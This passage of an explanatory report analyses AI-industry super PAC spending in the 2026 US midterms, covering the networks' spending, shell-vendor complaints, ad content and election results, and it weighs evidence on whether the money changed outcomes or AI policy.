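| Alex Mealer | Republican | Defending Our Values | $234,000 |
| Colin Allred | Democrat | Jobs and Democracy | $150,000 |
| Jace Yarbrough | Republican | American Mission | $130,000 |

American Mission concentrated on seats without an incumbent, where a few hundred thousand dollars can have a large effect. It paid for almost half of the advertising for Gober in his primary, according to the media tracking firm AdImpact. Gober, Steinmann and Yarbrough won their nominations. Sell had already led his first round when American Mission began spending on the runoff.

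Candidates did not always share the views of the networks that backed them. Public First's Republican arm backed Mealer, who told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and would help turn President Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws deemed too burdensome. Public First opposes overriding state laws unless strong federal safeguards come first.

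In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary, according to White. Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her in the general election. A tracker that lists only the race's total would show $1.1 million of AI money, but not that one group supported Buckhout and the other opposed her.

The networks spent against each other in Illinois. Think Big spent more than $1 million to help Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case, return to the House. Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million against him, and Donna Miller, a county commissioner, won the Democratic nomination. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reports these sums as part of a larger total for both industries. The crypto group Fairshake spent more than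 $10 million of that total, all against one Senate candidate, so the total is a poor measure of AI spending.

### Advertisements that rarely mention AI

FEC reports give the cost and general purpose of an advertisement but not its content. Researchers have to collect the ads themselves, and several who did found that most ads didn't discuss AI.

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), from the investigative group Bellingcat, has the largest collection. It analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many made no mention of AI. The networks also gave Democratic and Republican voters opposite messages. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while its sister committee American Mission promoted Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also ran ads that appeared to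 support or criticise Trump depending on the audience.

The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had catalogued more than 175 federal and state ads by August, and Jenkins reports that most did not highlight AI. The group warns in *Elections 2026* (2026) that it can't catalogue every digital ad. Neither collection is a random sample, but local reporting suggests the same pattern. In Texas, the closest an ad for Steinmann came to mentioning AI was a promise to "promote and advance American innovation". An Oregon ad praised Representative Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma".

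Besides the early attacks on Bores, the exceptions included an ad by Alliance for a Better Future in the Kansas Senate race that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit, according to White.

Public opinion is a likely reason for the silence. Bot Mutiny reports that Data for Progress, a polling group, surveyed over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate. Guardrails Alliance, which had an interest in that answer, paid for the poll. Still, an ad about jobs or drug prices is less risky for a candidate than one about AI.

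### The general election

Five days before the vote, Sledge used FEC records and independent race ratings to report that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of his analysis, about 31 percent of Leading the Future's $7.4 million in general-election money had gone to competitive races, and all of that share was for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina.

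The final share of spending that went to competitive races was higher because Leading the Future's committees kept spending on Graham. If all $4.8 million spent supporting her counted as general-election money, that share would be perhaps a tenth of the two networks' total. This is an overestimate because some of the money helped her in a primary runoff.

White calculated that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races. Her result differs from Sledge's because they count different spending. Sledge counts only AI groups and only the general election. White combines AI and crypto spending and counts primaries with close polling, so her total includes the Bores race and $64 million that crypto groups spent on the Ohio Senate election.

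Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had pulled back because they had misjudged how much voters disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. A Public First spokesman, a less neutral source, said, "Leading the Future is going dark." Leading the Future didn't respond to Sledge's request for comment.

Spending on safe seats can also be a deliberate strategy. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim may be to win "a few friends in Congress", since a small number of members can be enough to block a bill. A group with that aim has little reason to pay for expensive battleground campaigns.

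### Payments through two Delaware companies

Spending reports show that most of Leading the Future's campaign spending went to one company per affiliate. American Mission has reported paying Summit Ridge Media Group $17.4 million since December 2025, and Think Big has reported paying Lantern Production Consultants $21.3 million. The listed services include ad production, airtime purchases and consulting.

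On 5 May 2026, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against both committees. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the two firms as shell companies meant to conceal how the super PACs spend their money. By the time of the complaint, each committee had sent more than 90 percent of its spending to its firm, over $10 million in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both firms were registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025 and listed mail centres as their official addresses. Birnbaum (2026) adds that neither had any public presence.

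A committee can legally use a main contractor. It normally has to report the firm it pays, but not everyone that firm hires. The complaint therefore depends on whether Summit Ridge and Lantern are real vendors. Campaign Legal Center argues that they aren't, because they appeared shortly after the super PACs did and don't seem to operate at arm's length from them.

Shared consultants can be evidence of illegal coordination between a candidate and a super PAC supporting that candidate, but outsiders can't look for them when the reports name only an intermediary. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, suggested to The Intercept that some vendors may simply not want the public to know that they work for these groups.

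Leading the Future told WIRED that its methods are legal. No regulator has ruled on the complaint, and the FEC can't act on it until the commission has a quorum. For now, the reports show how much the committees spent on each candidate, but most of the businesses that did the work remain unknown.

### Spending outside FEC reports

Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, also paid for messages that do not appear in the independent expenditure totals. A marketing agency working for it offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video, according to WIRED reporting by Taylor Lorenz. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reproduces parts of her story. The campaign first sought lifestyle and family influencers with left-leaning audiences. In the suggested wording, influencers would warn that China could take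 American jobs and children's personal data if it won the AI race, and end with "I'm Team USA!!!"

Two influencers labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the sponsor. Such messages name no candidate, so no FEC report covers them. The $5,000 offer indicates the rough price, but nobody has published the number of videos or the total cost.

State elections are another large gap. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has funded super PACs that were ready to spend $65 million on state-level candidates, according to New York Times reporting cited by Jenkins. Meta also joined Google in creating California Leads, a $10 million committee for that state's legislative races. These figures are budgets, and the recorded spending is lower. In Texas, for example, a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries, including races for the legislature and for comptroller, the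 state's chief financial officer.

The two main networks also spent money on state races. Leading the Future spent $800,000 helping Ty Masterson win the Republican primary for governor of Kansas and pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Public First also ran ads for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. The $79 million total excludes this money because it covers only seats in Congress.

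## Whether the spending worked: election results and other evidence

Both networks backed many primary winners but did much worse in close November races. Most of the Democrats and Republicans they supported did about as well as their parties, so it is hard to tell whether the advertising helped or hurt them. There is even less evidence that the money changed AI policy.

### The primaries

Twenty-five of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future backed had won their primaries by July, and its main target, Alex Bores, had lost his.

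Bores was also the candidate Public First spent the most on. But several Republicans it supported in Texas and Alabama won their nominations, and Jesse Jackson Jr., whom it opposed in Illinois, lost.

White's election-night tally, *Election results*, covers 88 seats where crypto and AI groups had spent money on the primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money had gone to the winning side.

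Primary wins are also weak evidence of what voters think about AI. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an ad for Chris Gober in Texas that mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Gober won, but voters could like that ad without supporting a national framework for AI regulation.

### The November results

Leading the Future spent more supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina than any other general-election candidate, and she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat, by 4.4 points. The table lists that race and others where the amounts spent are known. It uses figures from Sataua and White, and the vote shares are from the morning after the election.

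| Race | Candidate | Network | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
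| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

Leading the Future's record in competitive general-election races depends on which races count as competitive. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups active in AI politics, writes that the network lost every such race it entered. But she also lists Moskowitz among its winners, and Sataua includes his seat among the most competitive. The network therefore won either none of three competitive races or one of four. Only about 4 percent of the $6.2 million it spent on the four candidates went to Moskowitz, so counting his race barely changes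 the share of money spent on winners.

Scorecards also depend on which election they count. Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Buckhout's primary, which she won before losing in November. That spending counts as a success if the scorecard uses primary results and a failure if it uses general election results.

Public First reported spending more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won. Its super PACs had raised only about $30 million from outside the network by the end of September, so the $63 million probably includes spending on issue advertising and state races, which federal totals leave out.

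Gage names nine of the network's candidates. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. With Leading the Future's four candidates included, all five Democrats won and one of the eight Republicans did. One of those Democrats, Scott Wiener, ran in San Francisco, where a Republican had almost no chance, but the pattern holds without him. A candidate's party would have predicted the result far better than which network had paid for the ads.

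It is doubtful that AI money deserves credit for even the one Republican win. Public First supported Ricketts in his primary, according to White, but the crypto network Fairshake spent about 50 times as much, $13.5 million, against his opponent in the general election.

Smaller AI groups had lopsided records. Alliance for a Better Future, which favours the industry, supported Republicans in the Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas Senate races, and all four lost. Gage credits two groups critical of the industry, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, with defeating all 11 of their targets, but that total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. The national swing can't easily explain the defeat of the tenth, Los Angeles Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

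### How the networks read the results

Leading the Future did not claim victory. The network told Politico, in a statement that Gage reproduces, that it was committed to a "multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It has just over $20 million left, according to Stan.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports, and its co-founder Brad Carson told Politico, "We showed our might." The first statement fairly describes Leading the Future's close races. But it omits that most of the Republicans Public First backed lost, although the network had set out to build support for AI safeguards in both parties.

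Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

### Why a win rate misleads

Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, provides the best worked example. One of its spokesmen told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of the 93 races it spent on, a success rate of about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, then sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. (Her counts add up to 84 of 92, so she and Fairshake evidently treated a few races differently.)

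Fairshake's win rate, on White's count, is 91 percent. Someone who backed the same 74 favourites and flipped a coin in the other 18 races would expect 83 wins out of 92, or 90 percent. A group's win rate therefore mostly reflects how many safe races it enters.

White calculates that about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Fairshake lost three of the four general elections she considers competitive, including the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won despite $64 million in crypto spending against him.

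Leading the Future's record of 25 wins out of 28 is hard to interpret without the same breakdown, because the network sometimes joined races late, as it did with Tom Sell's in Texas.

White's well-known total of $250 million combines about $170 million of crypto money with $79 million of AI money. On the morning after the election, she reported that the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then and had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides. Most of that was crypto money spent in Ohio. The AI groups' spending in the nine races adds up to only about $7 million, roughly a tenth of the $74.7 million, so the larger figure does not represent the AI industry's losses.

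### Why the results can't show cause

The national swing toward Democrats is the biggest obstacle to judging whether the spending worked. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and Gage reports that they flipped more than 40 House seats. They also won Republican-held Senate seats in Kansas, where AI groups had spent just $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists crypto spending but no AI spending. Graham might well have lost South Carolina even if no AI super PAC had spent for or against him.

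Other big spenders lost on the same night. Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*. So the AI groups' poor results may have had nothing to do with AI.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that AI did matter. Newsweek had scored every sitting member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. But the article doesn't give the share of boosters among the House Republicans who kept their seats. If most House Republicans are boosters, most of the losers would be too, even if AI had no effect on the results. The Senate figures are weaker evidence, since only two of the five defeated Republicans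 were boosters.

Groups pick candidates partly because the candidates look likely to win, so the groups' win rate would be high even if their ads did nothing. Groups may also spend most where a candidate they support is at risk of losing, which makes the spending look harmful. A fair test would compare similar candidates with and without AI money, but the groups did not assign their money at random.

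### What research on advertising finds

Most randomised tests of political advertising in other elections have found small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments with about 34,000 people, testing 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race. Watching an ad moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points. The researchers couldn't distinguish the effect on vote choice from zero.

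*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, mostly on canvassing, phone calls and mail. Its best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero, but it found persuasive effects in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters can't rely on party labels.

Television advertising can have a larger effect for a short time. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with the Texas governor's re-election campaign that randomised the timing and volume of about $2 million in advertising across media markets. The heaviest volume raised his support by roughly five points, but most of the gain had disappeared about a week later. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United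 States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared neighbouring media markets from 2000 to 2018 and found larger effects in lower-profile races than in presidential ones.

These results make primaries the most promising place for an AI super PAC to spend, and both networks spent most of their money there. In South Carolina, Graham needed about 2.2 percent of voters to switch from Andrews to her, so an effect of 0.7 points would have fallen well short. A large advantage in television advertising during the last week might have been enough, but Andrews was advertising too.

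None of these studies tested an ad from a sponsor that voters dislike. Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that Graham had more than three times as much support from pro-AI groups as any other candidate. That spending could have lost her votes by giving her opponent, Andrews, something to attack. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline", but Andrews could have attacked her over data centres anyway, so there is no good way to separate the effect of the spending from the effect of the data centre issue itself.

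### What voters think of AI and data centres

Polls show wide concern about AI. In a CNN poll in September, more than 75 percent of respondents had fears and concerns about its growth, according to Rouhandeh. A Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, according to Newsweek. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, Gage reports. The exit poll figure needs the most caution, because people readily call an issue important when a pollster names it, and the figure doesn't show which way the issue influenced their vote.

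Local ballot measures are better evidence because people voted on the issue itself rather than a candidate. Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Towns that hold such votes usually already have a dispute over a project, so the results probably overstate opposition elsewhere.

Opponents of data centres also far outspent the AI super PACs. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, according to Newsweek, while Rouhandeh puts direct spending by pro-AI groups at a little over $29 million.

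This opposition doesn't amount to support for Public First's programme. A voter can object to a data centre because of electricity bills and have no view on whether AI companies should publish their safety plans. Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average scores on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The two networks disagree mainly about how far federal law should override state AI laws, not about data centres, the issue that hurt Republicans in November.

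Some campaigners want to use the public mood to drive AI money out of politics by urging candidates to refuse it. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to "make AI money politically toxic", according to Gage. But a candidate who returns a cheque from an AI executive still can't stop a super PAC from running ads. The candidate can only disown the ads, and opponents may bring them up regardless.

### Whether lawmakers changed position

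Before the New York primary, White told NPR that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI rules (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, carried by Michigan Public, 2026). In her view, a major aim of the spending was "sending a message to other candidates".

If the message worked, politicians should have become more cautious about regulating AI. The closest example is New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul pressed legislators to soften after Leading the Future named the state as an early priority. But technology companies also lobby governors directly, and the election filings can't show which pressure influenced Hochul, if either did. Micah Lasher, who co-sponsored the act, campaigned on AI safety and won the seat Bores sought.

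Leading the Future can claim little success at the federal level. The House passed its moratorium on state AI laws before the network existed, so the industry had influence there without a super PAC. The attempt to revive preemption failed after the network was running.

Some Republicans instead moved closer to voters' views. Husted, whom Newsweek scored as a booster, sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have kept consumers and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres require. Newsweek describes it as a "last-ditch effort" to change the politics of AI. The bill failed, and Husted lost to Brown, who had attacked him over tax breaks for data centres.

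### The claim that a few donors are buying policy

The watchdog group Public Citizen calls committees built on the Fairshake model "corporate supremacist" super PACs, Sledge reports. Campaign Legal Center makes a related argument about the concentration of AI money among a small group of companies, executives and investors.

Donor records support the watchdogs' claim that funding is concentrated among a few donors, at least for Leading the Future. The watchdogs are also right about the purpose of the spending, because the networks openly say they want to change AI law.

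It is harder to show that the donors got what they paid for. To explain why the companies' plan went badly, Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that they "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The money also came from opposing sides. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, counts $27.9 million from super PACs that favour the industry and $44.4 million from those that want more safeguards or oppose the industry's power.

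Public First says it exists to protect politicians from the kind of attack the watchdogs describe. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that AI companies all want deregulation, but a poor one to the complaint about concentration, since Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit $40 million, according to Gage, and other large donors remain anonymous. Leading the Future says it wants consistent national rules with guardrails and cites its support for the RAISE Act, though it backed only the weaker final version.

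Research on whether money influences lawmaking is mixed. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Votes may be the wrong measure, though, because much of the work on a bill happens before members vote.

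*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donors get more access. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members, all of whom were donors, but told only a randomly selected group of offices that they were. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to be available when they knew they would be meeting donors. Super PACs don't give to candidates, so the finding may not apply to them exactly. But it suggests that a group might spend money on a safe seat to gain access to the winner, even if its ads don't change the result.
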